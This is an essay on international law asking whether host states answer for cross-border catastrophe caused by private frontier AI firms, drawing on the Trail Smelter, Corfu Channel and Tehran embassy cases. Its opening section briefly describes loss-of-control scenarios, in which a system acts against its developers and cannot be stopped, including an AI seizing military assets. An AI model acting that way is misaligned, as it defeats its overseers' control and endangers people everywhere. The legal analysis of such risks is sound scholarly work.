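# State duties to prevent cross-border harm from risky AI development

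## When a state answers for what private firms do

Under international law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in other states. The duty covers the activities of private companies as well as those of the government. Courts and arbitrators have applied versions of it to smelter fumes, naval mines and greenhouse gases. No court has yet applied it to AI development.

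A few private firms, most of them in the United States and China, develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their intended successors. Some of these firms' staff say the technology could kill people everywhere. If they are right, a family in Peru runs the same risk as a family in San Francisco. Peru's government has no say in what a Californian company trains or what precautions it takes, and it cannot send an inspector. But it may have a legal claim against the host state, the state on whose territory the firm develops AI.

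AI could cause a catastrophe through loss of control or large-scale misuse. In a loss of control, a system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) gives the example of a general AI able to seize military assets. In large-scale misuse, a person uses a capable system to cause harm, for instance by engineering a pathogen that spreads, or by breaking into the computers that run hospitals and power grids in many countries at once. The difference matters in law because the danger starts on the host state's territory when a firm loses control of its own system, but when a criminal abroad misuses the system, the damage results from someone else's deliberate act. Governments disagree about how much each must do to stop even ordinary cyberattacks that start on its territory, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International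 Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

### When a firm's act counts as the state's

The most direct way to hold a state responsible for a firm's act is to treat the act as the state's own, under rules that lawyers call attribution. The main text is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, finished in 2001. Under these articles, private conduct is not, as such, the state's conduct. In its commentary, the ILC concedes that the law could in theory charge a state with everything its nationals, residents and companies do, but says the law avoids this both to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organization and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own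 account.

The exceptions are narrow. Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as legislatures, courts, ministries and police, down to the local level, but not private AI firms. The article still matters for AI because it makes a federal state responsible for the conduct of its state and local governments. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, told the United States to do all it could to halt an execution in Arizona, and held that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. By the same reasoning, what California's legislature does or fails to do about AI counts as the conduct of the United States.

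Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and these can include private companies. The ILC's example is a railway company with police powers, whose use of those powers counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. Training a model and selling access to it looks a lot like selling tickets. The state can be responsible, however, if a government agency or its contractor uses an AI system to exercise public power, and Chesterman argues that the state would then answer for the system even if it went beyond its intended protocols.

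A claimant would probably rely most on Article 8, since governments buy from AI firms and sometimes subsidize them. Under it, a state answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is Nicaragua's claim against the United States, which funded and supplied the contra rebels. The ICJ found that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on them, did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test, "overall control", but even that required the state to help plan and supervise military operations as well as pay for them. The ILC thought the tribunal was answering a different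 legal question.

State ownership of a firm does not by itself make the state responsible for the firm's conduct. When a state-owned oil company seized property, a tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to the state without proof that the state had used its stake to direct it. Government contracts, grants or shareholdings therefore seem insufficient to make a state responsible for what an AI firm does. The case for responsibility would be stronger if a government ordered a firm to train a particular system and directed the work that went wrong. Even then, the claim could fail, because a state that gives a private party lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully.

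Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that the continuing occupation, though not the initial seizure, became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. The ILC adds that verbal approval is generally not enough, so a president's boasts about the country's leading AI companies would not by themselves make the state responsible for their accidents.

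The International Law Commission treats its list of grounds for attributing conduct to a state as closed, unless the state has made a special undertaking. None of the listed grounds covers a firm that trains a model for its own commercial reasons.

### The state's own failure to take care

A state can still be responsible for what it failed to do about the firm. In 1923 assassins in Greece killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the Greek-Albanian border. The League of Nations put the legal questions to a group of jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. Even then, the state is responsible for its own neglect and not for the murder itself. In the embassy case, Iran was likewise responsible at first for failing to protect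 the building, and later adopted the occupation as its own.

UNIDIR draws two conditions from the ICJ's judgments. The state must know of or anticipate the danger, and it must have some power over the source. Both would be open to dispute in an AI case, though a host state could hardly deny having power over a company it can tax, license and search.

Lawyers use three terms loosely in this area of law. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers, Ridings (2025) complained that states had mixed them up in their submissions to the ICJ. The ILC appointed Ridings in 2025 to lead its current work on the subject. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, ILC member Oyarzábal (2026) proposed a way to fit the terms together.

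- The no-harm rule is the foundation: a state may not use its territory, or let it be used, so as to cause serious harm to other states.
- The duty of prevention is the forward-looking side of that rule. It requires a state to act on a risk of significant cross-border harm before the harm occurs.
- Due diligence is the degree of care the state must take, and a court judges it by what the state did.

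Suppose a chemical plant stands a mile from a border. The no-harm rule gives the neighboring state its grounds for complaint. The duty of prevention requires the host state to license and inspect the plant before anything leaks. Due diligence is the standard for judging whether the licensing and inspections were good enough.

Oyarzábal places the duty of prevention within environmental law, which limits how far his scheme can apply to AI. An engineered pathogen might count as environmental harm, but the collapse of a banking system would not, so a claimant in that case would have to rely on the broader no-harm rule, which is much less detailed. Several states told the ICJ in its climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond the environment, but the question remains unsettled.

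How much care a state must take depends on the case. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists factors that raise or lower the standard, including the state's knowledge, its capacity, its control over the source, the degree of risk and the severity of the possible harm. In a resolution on the environment outside any state's jurisdiction, the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, described the minimum as appropriate rules and vigilance in enforcing them on public and private operators. For frontier AI, most of Besson's factors point to a high standard, because the possible harm is extremely severe and the host states are rich and technically able. A government could still dispute what it knew and the degree of risk by saying that experts disagree.

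Chesterman applies the duty directly to AI. He argues that, without a treaty, a state whose territory hosts a dangerous AI system must exercise due diligence to prevent harm to other states and notify them if it occurs. He concedes that notification may do little against a catastrophe. An injured state also faces the problem of proving where the system came from, and he suggests a global rule that AI conduct remain traceable to some entity present in at least one state. This is one scholar's reading of general rules, and a court could read them differently.

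### Effort and outcome

International lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A doctor's duty to treat patients competently is an obligation of conduct, so a patient's death does not necessarily mean the doctor did anything wrong. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of result, and breaches it if the parcel arrives on Saturday, however hard the courier tried.

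A state's duty of due diligence, like a doctor's duty to a patient, is judged by effort rather than outcome. It requires the state to "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", in a formula that Ridings quotes. A host state that regulated its AI firms seriously could therefore escape responsibility even if one of them lost control of a system and people abroad died.

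States can agree to a stricter rule. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface from space objects launched from its territory, however careful it was. Chesterman calls this an interesting model, but it exists because states agreed to it, and customary law has no equivalent for AI. Strict liability would make host states pay for smaller AI disasters. It would add little for the largest ones, because there may be no one left to compensate. Any legal protection against those has to come from the care a state takes beforehand.

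In practice, the line between duties of effort and duties of result is less clear than the labels suggest. In Colozza, an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison without his having had actual notice of the trial. The European Court of Human Rights said that the right to a fair trial required a result, but it decided the case by looking at what more Italy could have done. The International Law Commission concluded that the distinction may help to show when a breach has occurred but has no direct consequences under its articles. Oyarzábal goes further and says that once a rule specifies what diligence requires, taking those steps is the required result.

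### Where the rules come from

The rules of international law come mainly from treaties, custom and general principles of law. A treaty binds the states that join it, so a host state can avoid an AI treaty by staying out. The claim that host states must restrain their AI firms rests chiefly on custom, which binds all states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. A general principle exists only if the community of nations recognizes it, according to draft conclusions of the International Law Commission (2025). Ridings lists as unresolved whether due diligence is such a principle in its own right.

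A state can also bind itself by a unilateral act. France did so in 1974 when it committed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in principle a host state could make a similar commitment about AI.

Most of the material on the no-harm rule comes from decisions and expert texts, which carry different weights. An arbitral award or an ICJ judgment binds only the parties to the case, though later courts treat it as evidence of what the law is. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an international body. It binds nobody, but courts and governments give it great weight. International Law Commission (ILC) texts are drafted by experts. Some describe rules that states already follow and others propose improvements, so their authority varies. The ILC's articles on state responsibility are among the most authoritative, and Chesterman describes them as now accepted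 as custom. According to the preamble of the ILC's separate *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". That text never became a treaty, so a claimant who relied on one of its articles would have to show that the article reflects custom.

### The Alabama and the Island of Palmas

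A state's duty to prevent private firms from harming other states long predates AI. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the Alabama, for the Confederacy. Britain was neutral, and the American minister in London had warned its government about the ship, but the government failed to stop it from leaving in 1862. The Alabama went on to capture or destroy dozens of Union merchant vessels. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two governments agreed to send the dispute to arbitrators, who would judge Britain by a standard of due diligence. The tribunal decided in 1872 that Britain had not met that standard and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

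Two parts of the arbitrators' reasoning bear on AI. They held that the care Britain owed increased with the danger a lapse would create for the warring sides. They also rejected the argument that English law had given the government too little power to act. A host state that cited its lack of an AI statute would be making much the same argument, and the ILC's rule that a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach leaves little room for it. The case is a limited precedent because it concerned a neutral state's duties in wartime, and because Britain accepted the standard for the arbitration while denying that it had been the law in 1862.

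The Island of Palmas award of 1928 gave a reason for the duty that does not depend on war. The Netherlands and the United States both claimed a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and the arbitrator, Max Huber, awarded it to the Netherlands. As Ridings recounts, Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive right to act on its territory comes with an obligation to protect the rights of other states there, including their inviolability and the rights of their nationals. The dispute did not involve cross-border harm, so Huber did not rule on it. But his reasoning extends fairly easily to AI, since only the American government, and not Peru's, may send inspectors into a Californian laboratory.

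## The Trail smelter: a private factory's fumes across a border

The best-known case of a private business damaging a neighboring country concerns a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, a town in British Columbia seven miles from the American border. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada had owned the plant since 1906. Smelting releases the sulfur in ore as sulfur dioxide, a gas that injures crops and kills trees. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two 409-foot stacks and greatly increased production, and by 1930 the plant was emitting 300 to 350 tons of sulfur a day. Some of the gas traveled down the Columbia River valley into Stevens County, Washington, where it damaged farms and forests.

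### From a farmer's complaint to a treaty

J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage and paid some farmers. In Canada it had dealt with such complaints by buying the land or the right to send smoke over it. But Washington State barred foreigners from owning land (van de Kerkhof, 2011, *The Trail Smelter Case Re-examined*), so the company could not buy out the American farmers. In 1928 the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and individual settlements stopped.

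The farmers could not sue either, because a Washington court had no power over a Canadian company and Canadian courts would not hear claims about damage to foreign land. *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny*, an essay written 65 years after the final award, attributes the arbitration to an "antique English rule of civil procedure". The farmers went to their congressmen, who passed the matter to the federal government, and in 1927 it took the complaint to Canada.

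The two governments first asked the International Joint Commission, a body set up under a 1909 treaty on their shared waters, to investigate. In 1931 the commission recommended a payment of $350,000 for all damage up to the start of 1932, and told the company to build plants that would turn its waste sulfur into acid, which it did. Emissions fell from about 10,000 tons of sulfur a month in 1930 to 3,400 in 1932, partly because business was bad, but by 1935 they had risen to 6,800. The United States complained that the damage was continuing.

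In 1935 the governments signed a convention, which the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1952) reprints with the awards that followed. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and to submit the remaining questions to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman. They would decide whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington since 1932, what Canada owed for it, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, and under what rules it should operate. Canada also promised to take whatever action their decision required. The arbitrators later remarked that Canada had assumed international responsibility for the damage by signing, so they did not have to find that it had been careless.

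### The awards

The tribunal toured the valley, inspected the plant and heard witnesses in three cities. American experts mostly blamed sulfur dioxide for the dying trees, while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, fire and bad logging. Witnesses on both sides thought surface winds carried the gas. The arbitrators rejected that theory after studying data from automatic recorders that the two governments had placed along the valley. The gas had often reached places many miles apart at the same time, which suggested that it flowed down the valley high in the air and then mixed downward.

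In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, including $16,000 for timber. The United States had asked for about $2.1 million, including interest. The arbitrators would estimate a loss once they had proof of injury, but they rejected whole categories of claim. They found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock or property in the town of Northport. They considered the losses of local shopkeepers, whose customers had become poorer, too indirect to compensate. They also refused to award damages for the violation of American sovereignty, which the United States had measured by the cost of its investigations.

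The rule that made the case famous comes from the final award of March 1941. In that decision, the arbitrators also found that the United States had not proved any damage since October 1937, and they awarded it nothing for those years.

### The rule and its American sources

The arbitrators had to decide whether the smelter must stop causing damage. They held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, or to people or property there. The word "permit" extends the rule to damage caused by private firms. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the claimant establishes the injury by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that usually decides a civil suit.

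Canada did not dispute the general principle, which the tribunal traced back to the Alabama arbitration and earlier. The difficulty was deciding what counted as an injurious act. The arbitrators found no international decision on air or water pollution, so they turned to the United States Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states. They thought it reasonable to follow those cases by analogy where international law had no contrary rule. The convention required them to apply both American and international law, and they avoided choosing between the two by finding that both led to the same result.

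The closest American case was Georgia's suit against two private copper smelters just over its border in Tennessee, which Georgia brought after Tennessee gave it no help. In 1907 the Supreme Court held that a sovereign could fairly demand that people beyond its control stop destroying its forests with acid gas. The two conditions came from water cases, in which Missouri sued Illinois over Chicago's sewage and New York sued New Jersey over plans to discharge sewage into New York Bay. Both plaintiffs lost because the Court required serious harm and very strong proof before it would control one state at the request of another. Legal Planet's *The Supreme Court's Earliest Pollution Cases* (2022) traces this line of precedent through the Trail award and into the Rio Declaration of 1992.

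Missouri lost partly because its own towns also put sewage in the river, and the Court let Illinois rely on the standard Missouri had set. By the same reasoning, China would have a weak claim against the United States if Chinese firms trained equally dangerous AI systems with no greater care. This objection would not apply to Peru if no Peruvian firms trained such systems.

The tribunal also held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter". That wording is loose under the attribution rules that the International Law Commission later wrote down, because the company was not an arm of the Canadian state. In its next sentence, the tribunal came closer to the modern view, finding that Canada had a duty, apart from the convention, to see that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's international obligations.

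The award gives little guidance on how much care that duty required because, as McIntyre (2020) observes in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, the two states had already settled Canada's legal responsibility. The tribunal went beyond requiring care in one respect, ruling that compensation would be due for future damage even if the smelter obeyed every regulation, provided the governments agreed on how to handle the claims. That resembles an obligation of result, but the ruling rested on powers that Canada had granted by treaty.

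### Running a smelter by the weather

In 1938 the tribunal did not know enough to set permanent limits, so it ordered a trial period that ran until October 1940. It appointed two scientists, one originally designated by each government, and gave them power to direct how the smelter operated. The smelter had to employ a meteorologist they approved. Their staff sampled the air with balloons and aircraft.

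The research found that the fumes were often worst on summer mornings because gas collected overnight in a layer high above the valley. When the sun warmed the ground, the layer broke up and the gas came down along the whole valley at once, with little or no warning from the recorders. The only protection was to cut emissions before dawn. In winter the gas usually drifted down the valley over two to eight hours, so a high reading near the smelter left time to respond.

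The permanent rules of 1941 set hourly limits that depended on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. In the tables, which the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (2006) reproduces, the limits run from zero, for the hours around dawn in still air with an unfavorable wind, up to 11 tons of sulfur an hour. Other rules could override the tables:

- In the growing season, if the wind was unfavorable and the recorder nearest the smelter showed 0.3 parts per million of sulfur dioxide for 40 minutes, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour. If the air was also still, it had to stop them completely.
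- In rain or snow it had to cut them by two tons an hour.
- Even within the limits, it had to go lower whenever prudent operation required.

The smelter had to keep its original instrument records and send both governments a monthly summary. Investigators from either country could inspect the plant at all reasonable times. From 1943 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a panel of two or three scientists would decide. The tribunal rejected an American proposal for a fixed payment whenever the recorders' readings passed a certain level, because it thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

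This is an early example of an international body regulating a private plant in detail. The regulation worked through Canada, the host state, because the company was not a party to the case and Canada had promised to carry out the decision.

A similar regime for a frontier AI firm might test what its models can do, much as the recorders at Trail measured sulfur. A result above a set level would oblige the firm to pause training or tighten its security. Foreign governments would receive the records and could send inspectors into the laboratory. This is inference, since the award concerns only fumes. The summer mornings at Trail also suggest a weakness in relying on tests. If a dangerous ability can develop without showing up in them, a firm that waits for a bad result will act too late.

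### How far the comparison with an AI firm goes

Like frontier AI developers, the Trail smelter's owner was a private company running a lawful and profitable business in a state that could regulate it. A host state could not avoid the Trail rule by pointing out that the firm is private or that its products are valuable.

The smelter's value did affect the remedy. The arbitrators wanted it to keep operating, and they expected their rules to prevent damage without unreasonably restricting its output. The case therefore gives little support to a state that wants a tribunal to stop all frontier training, unless the state can show that no lesser precaution would work.

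But at Trail the damage had already happened. The tribunal could compare crop yields inside and outside the affected area and check them against years of gas readings. Nobody can measure the damage from a future AI catastrophe, and the Trail rule covers injury that the claimant has established. The tribunal did act against future harm, but the convention allowed this only if it first found past damage. Later cases about rivers address whether a state can breach its duty before anyone suffers harm.

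The award mentions one dispute about danger alone. The Swiss canton of Solothurn asked the federal court to ban shooting at a range in neighboring Aargau that endangered its territory. The court granted the ban, but later allowed shooting to resume once Aargau had made improvements. It thought Solothurn went too far in demanding an end to all danger, and that a canton need not take more precautions at a border than in its interior.

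A state complaining about AI could cite the original ban, and the host state could cite everything after it. Comparing how a government treats foreigners with how it treats its own residents makes sense for a shooting range, because a canton will normally protect its own residents. The comparison works badly for a technology that might kill people everywhere, because a government that risked its own population's lives to stay ahead in AI would be treating foreigners no worse than its citizens and would pass the test.

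Trail also involved a single source and a single neighbor. Even so, much of the case was about what had caused the damage, partly because an American smelter at Northport had polluted the same area until 1921 and fires had burned much of the forest. Harm from AI could be much harder to trace. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's openly available model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the company that deployed it may be liable, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is responsible. A system that escaped from one firm's laboratory would resemble the Trail case more than an open model modified by thousands of companies would.

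The tribunal's treatment of the shopkeepers could also matter. An AI-assisted attack on a country's banks would do much of its damage through people who could no longer pay their bills. A tribunal that followed the Trail approach might compensate the banks but no one harmed indirectly.

Canada could easily pay to repair the harm at Trail. The governments agreed on $350,000 in compensation, and the tribunal added $78,000 plus interest. Tran argues that a catastrophic AI harm would exceed what any single state could remedy. For harm on that scale, the tribunal's operating rules for the smelter are a more useful precedent than the compensation.

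Canada consented, and it had some reason to, because the United States could easily have been the polluter. Van de Kerkhof notes that the United States had similar industry at Detroit, Buffalo and Niagara Falls, and the arbitrators themselves remarked that an American company might one day injure Canadian interests. Each government could expect to be the defendant next time, so both had reason to want a moderate rule and a fair tribunal. The United States and China might see AI the same way, since both host frontier AI firms. Peru hosts none, so neither the United States nor China would gain that kind of protection by agreeing to arbitrate with it.

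### What one award can prove

Scholars have doubted that the Trail award is good evidence of general international law. Canada had accepted responsibility by treaty before the tribunal met, the convention called for a solution "just to all parties concerned", and the arbitrators drew their rule mainly from the domestic law of one country. Van de Kerkhof calls the procedure unique, and quotes John Read, Canada's legal adviser at the time, who thought the dispute did not fit the ordinary categories of international arbitration. John Knox, a law professor, has argued that the case had the wrong tribunal, the wrong parties and the wrong law. According to *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny*, even the United States, which won the case, has since been equivocal about the legal status of the principle behind the award. This matters for AI because the United States would be the obvious defendant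 in many claims.

The arbitrators gave part of the reply in the award, where they said that Canada's duty existed apart from the convention. Later actions by states and courts provide stronger support. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm adopted a declaration on the environment. Its Principle 21 recognizes that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The Rio Declaration of 1992 repeated this almost word for word as Principle 2. Neither declaration is a treaty, but in 1996 the ICJ described the obligation as part of international law on the environment, and repeated the point in 1997 and 2010. McIntyre reports that many leading commentators now regard the duty of prevention as custom.

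*Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) argues that states' duty to prevent activities on their territory from harming other states was settled earlier, by the end of the 1940s. On that account, later debate has been about whether the victim or the operator of a dangerous industry should bear the loss when harm occurs anyway.

The declarations extended the rule to areas beyond any state's borders, such as the high seas. They also dropped the requirements that the harm be of serious consequence and be shown by clear and convincing evidence, although a court could still insist on strong proof before it found a breach. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities also set a lower threshold of "significant" harm.

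A state with a complaint about AI would therefore do better to cite the Rio text and the ICJ's endorsement of it than the Trail award alone. But Rio protects only the environment, and the Trail rule, which also protects people and property, concerns only fumes. A claim over failed banks or hospital computers would still have to rest on the broader no-harm rule.

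## The Corfu Channel mines: what a state knew or must have known

Albania denied knowing about the mines that crippled two British destroyers off its coast in 1946. The dispute became the first case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and it is still the main authority on what a state must know before it has to act. In the Trail smelter case, Canada could not deny knowing about the fumes, because farmers and diplomats had complained about them for years. The Corfu Channel case also resembles the misuse of an AI system more closely than Trail does, because outsiders may have laid the mines.

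### Two destroyers and an unknown minelayer

The Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers there, and Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass. On October 22 Britain sent four warships through, partly to see whether Albania would fire again. According to the ICJ in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine near the Albanian port of Saranda, and the Volage struck another while towing her to safety. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 mines from their moorings in the same stretch of water, which the navy had swept in 1944 and checked twice in 1945. The mines were of a German type and recently laid.

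Britain never dropped its claim that Albania had laid the mines, but it offered almost no evidence. Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships at the port of Sibenik a few days earlier. The Court sent experts to Sibenik to check his account. It still found the proof too weak, because so grave a charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and it never learned who laid the mines.

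Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever had laid it. The Court agreed, by eleven votes to five.

### Proving what a government knew

The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in Albanian waters. It said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that the state knew or ought to have known of an unlawful act there, or shift the burden of proof.

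Because a state controls its territory, other states may still ask it to explain what happened there, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it may have to say how it used its means of finding out. Its control also keeps a foreign victim from gathering direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The standard of proof remained high, since the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

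Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behavior. It had watched the channel closely since May 1946 and had fired on ships there. An officer who commanded the coastal defenses for about two weeks before the explosions testified that his lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep in November, Albania twice complained to the United Nations about the British ships but never protested against the minefield, though laying it without Albania's consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece immediately opened an inquiry into the explosions, but Albania did not.

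The other evidence concerned what lookouts could have seen from the shore. The Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area, passing within about 500 meters of the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts ran a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout post at St. George's Monastery. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 meters and could see it up to about 1,900 meters away. The experts concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying in ordinary weather, and the Court found that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

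Judge Zoričić disagreed. He pointed out that nobody knew when the mines were laid, so the weather at the time was also unknown. The monastery was 2,000 meters from the nearest mine, slightly beyond the range at which the observers had lost sight of the test ship. Lookouts might have seen ships pass without realizing they were laying mines. He also thought it unsafe to infer much from the diplomatic behavior of a new and inexperienced government.

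Britain had found the minefield by sweeping Albanian waters without permission. The Court relied on the evidence from the sweep but held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, Peru could not lawfully send agents into a Californian laboratory to collect evidence, however strong its suspicions.

### What Albania should have done

Albania's lawyer conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known about the mines in time to warn shipping, so most of the case depended on whether it knew. The Court based the duty to warn on basic considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping, and every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate the rights of others.

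The Court required Albania only to announce the minefield to shipping in general and to warn the approaching warships. It did not say that Albania had to stop the minelayers or clear the mines. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, leaving little time for a general notice, Albania had almost two hours between a lookout's report of the ships and the first explosion, and it did nothing.

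A warning would probably have been enough to save the ships. It would help much less against an engineered virus, but early notice that criminals had stolen a dangerous model could help other governments protect their hospitals and banks. A host state that knew of such a theft and kept quiet would be in much the same position as Albania.

*Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) treats the Corfu Channel rule as separate from the no-harm rule. The Corfu rule concerns acts contrary to other states' rights, while the no-harm rule covers significant harm even from lawful activities. On that view, the Corfu rule fits a case where a criminal attacks Peruvian hospitals using a model that runs on servers in the host state. It fits less well if the criminal downloads an open model and runs it elsewhere, because the attack no longer uses the host state's territory. If a firm loses control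 of a system it built lawfully, the no-harm rule is the more natural basis for a claim.

### Forty-seven years to collect

In December 1949 the Court awarded Britain £843,947, about $2.4 million at the time. Albania did not pay. After the war, Britain, France and the United States administered a stock of gold and set aside part of it for Albania, which Britain used to press for payment. In 1990 a British minister was still telling Parliament that Albania would get its gold only after paying the compensation (Hansard 1990).

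The two governments settled in 1992. According to a cable from the US Embassy in London, *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement* (1992), the British negotiator said he would name a figure but would not haggle, and wrote down $2 million. The Albanian minister accepted at once. In return, Britain agreed to the release of 1,574 kilograms of gold, worth far more. The claim closed on October 29, 1996, when the gold transfer was concluded (Hansard, 1996). Peru holds no American or Chinese gold to trade for payment, so it could find a judgment over AI against either country even harder to collect.

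### The Tehran embassy: knowledge and means both clear

Iran could not claim it was unaware when militants overran the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979. The attack lasted about three hours and the staff called for help repeatedly, but no police officer, soldier or official intervened. The International Court of Justice (1980) held that Iran had failed to take any appropriate steps to protect the embassy, and that this was due to "more than mere negligence or lack of appropriate means".

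The judges inferred from Iran's conduct on other occasions that it had the means to protect the US embassy in Tehran. When attackers seized the embassy in February 1979, Revolutionary Guards and a deputy prime minister arrived promptly and freed the ambassador. Three days before the November 1979 attack, police protected the building from a large crowd. Two days after that attack, the authorities quickly removed militants from an Iraqi consulate.

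Iran's duty was unusually strict because treaties on diplomatic relations oblige a host government to protect embassies. No treaty gives foreigners comparable protection from AI. But the Court's way of establishing that a state had the means to act could apply to AI firms. If a government had made a company delay a model over security fears, it could hardly claim in a later case that it had no power to intervene.

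### Whether a state has to go looking

A state has actual knowledge of a danger if its officials know about it, and constructive knowledge if they would have known had they taken proper care. In 1949 the Court inferred that Albania actually knew about the mines, so it did not have to decide whether Albania would have been responsible if it had simply neglected to post lookouts.

In *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez* (1949), Alvarez wrote that every state must watch over its territory as far as its means allow. Wherever a state has local authorities, he would presume that it knew of harmful acts or had a duty to know, and the state would have to prove any claim of ignorance. This goes further than the judgment, which left the burden of proof on Britain. Alvarez also believed that the Court should update old rules and create new ones, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the law was.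 In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Winiarski*, Winiarski held that a state is also responsible for failing to take the steps necessary to prevent an unlawful act, or to detect and punish those responsible.

In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the ICJ adopted a wider test for the duty to prevent genocide, holding that the duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it was not laying down a rule for every duty of prevention. Still, the judgment makes it harder to argue that international law only ever considers what officials actually knew.

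Oyarzábal urged the International Law Commission in July 2026 to examine the "ought to have known" standard more thoroughly, and argued that the more technological capability a state has, the more it should know. If the Commission agrees, states that can test AI models will find it harder to excuse their ignorance.

### Three governments and a dangerous model

Suppose a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Someone uses it to make one, the disease reaches Peru, and Peru brings a claim against the host state. The analysis below is inferred from the judgments.

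One government learns of the danger from a published risk report, in which the company describes the model's ability and admits that its safeguards could fail. If the law requires the company to send such reports to a ministry, Peru's case resembles Corfu Channel, where Albania's lookouts had orders to report every movement. If the company only posts the report on its website, the government could say that no official read it. Peru could prevent that defense by sending the report to the host government's foreign ministry before anything goes wrong. Iran clearly knew of the attack on the US embassy in Tehran because of the calls for help, and a voluntary United Nations norm on cyber operations, described by UNIDIR, likewise treats notice in good faith as enough.

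A government can learn from a report only what the report contains. If the company wrongly concluded that the risk was low, the government would not count as knowing otherwise under the 1949 reasoning. Peru would have to rely on the wider test and argue that a competent official would not have accepted the company's conclusion.

If staff at another government's model-testing institute found a dangerous ability, the state knew, because the institute is one of its organs. If the staff say they missed it, a court could have experts repeat the tests with the same tools and time, following the example of the monastery experiment in Corfu Channel. If the ability showed up easily, the court could infer that the staff had seen it. If it showed up only through a trick that criminals discovered later, the inference would fail for the reason Judge Zoričić gave, that a lookout may see a ship without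 seeing what it is doing.

Secrecy could also make it harder to prove what a state knew. Britain refused, for reasons of secrecy, to give the Court some of its naval orders for the October passage, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. A host state might withhold its institute's results on the same ground.

The third government has no institute, requires no reports and discourages its officials from making inquiries. The 1949 judgment gives Peru the least help against this government, because Albania's own vigilance was some of the best evidence against it. A state that keeps no watch creates no such evidence. If liability depended only on actual knowledge, a government could therefore be legally safer by never testing anything.

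Peru could still demand an explanation, and the government could not just plead ignorance. If the government refused to investigate the company, Peru could point to Albania's failure to hold an inquiry. But in 1949 that failure supported other evidence that the lookouts must have seen the minelayers, and a refusal to investigate would probably not be enough alone. The government would very likely lose under Alvarez's test. It would also very likely lose under the 2007 test, if a court extended that test beyond genocide, because a rich state with officials and police in the company's home city could have found out.

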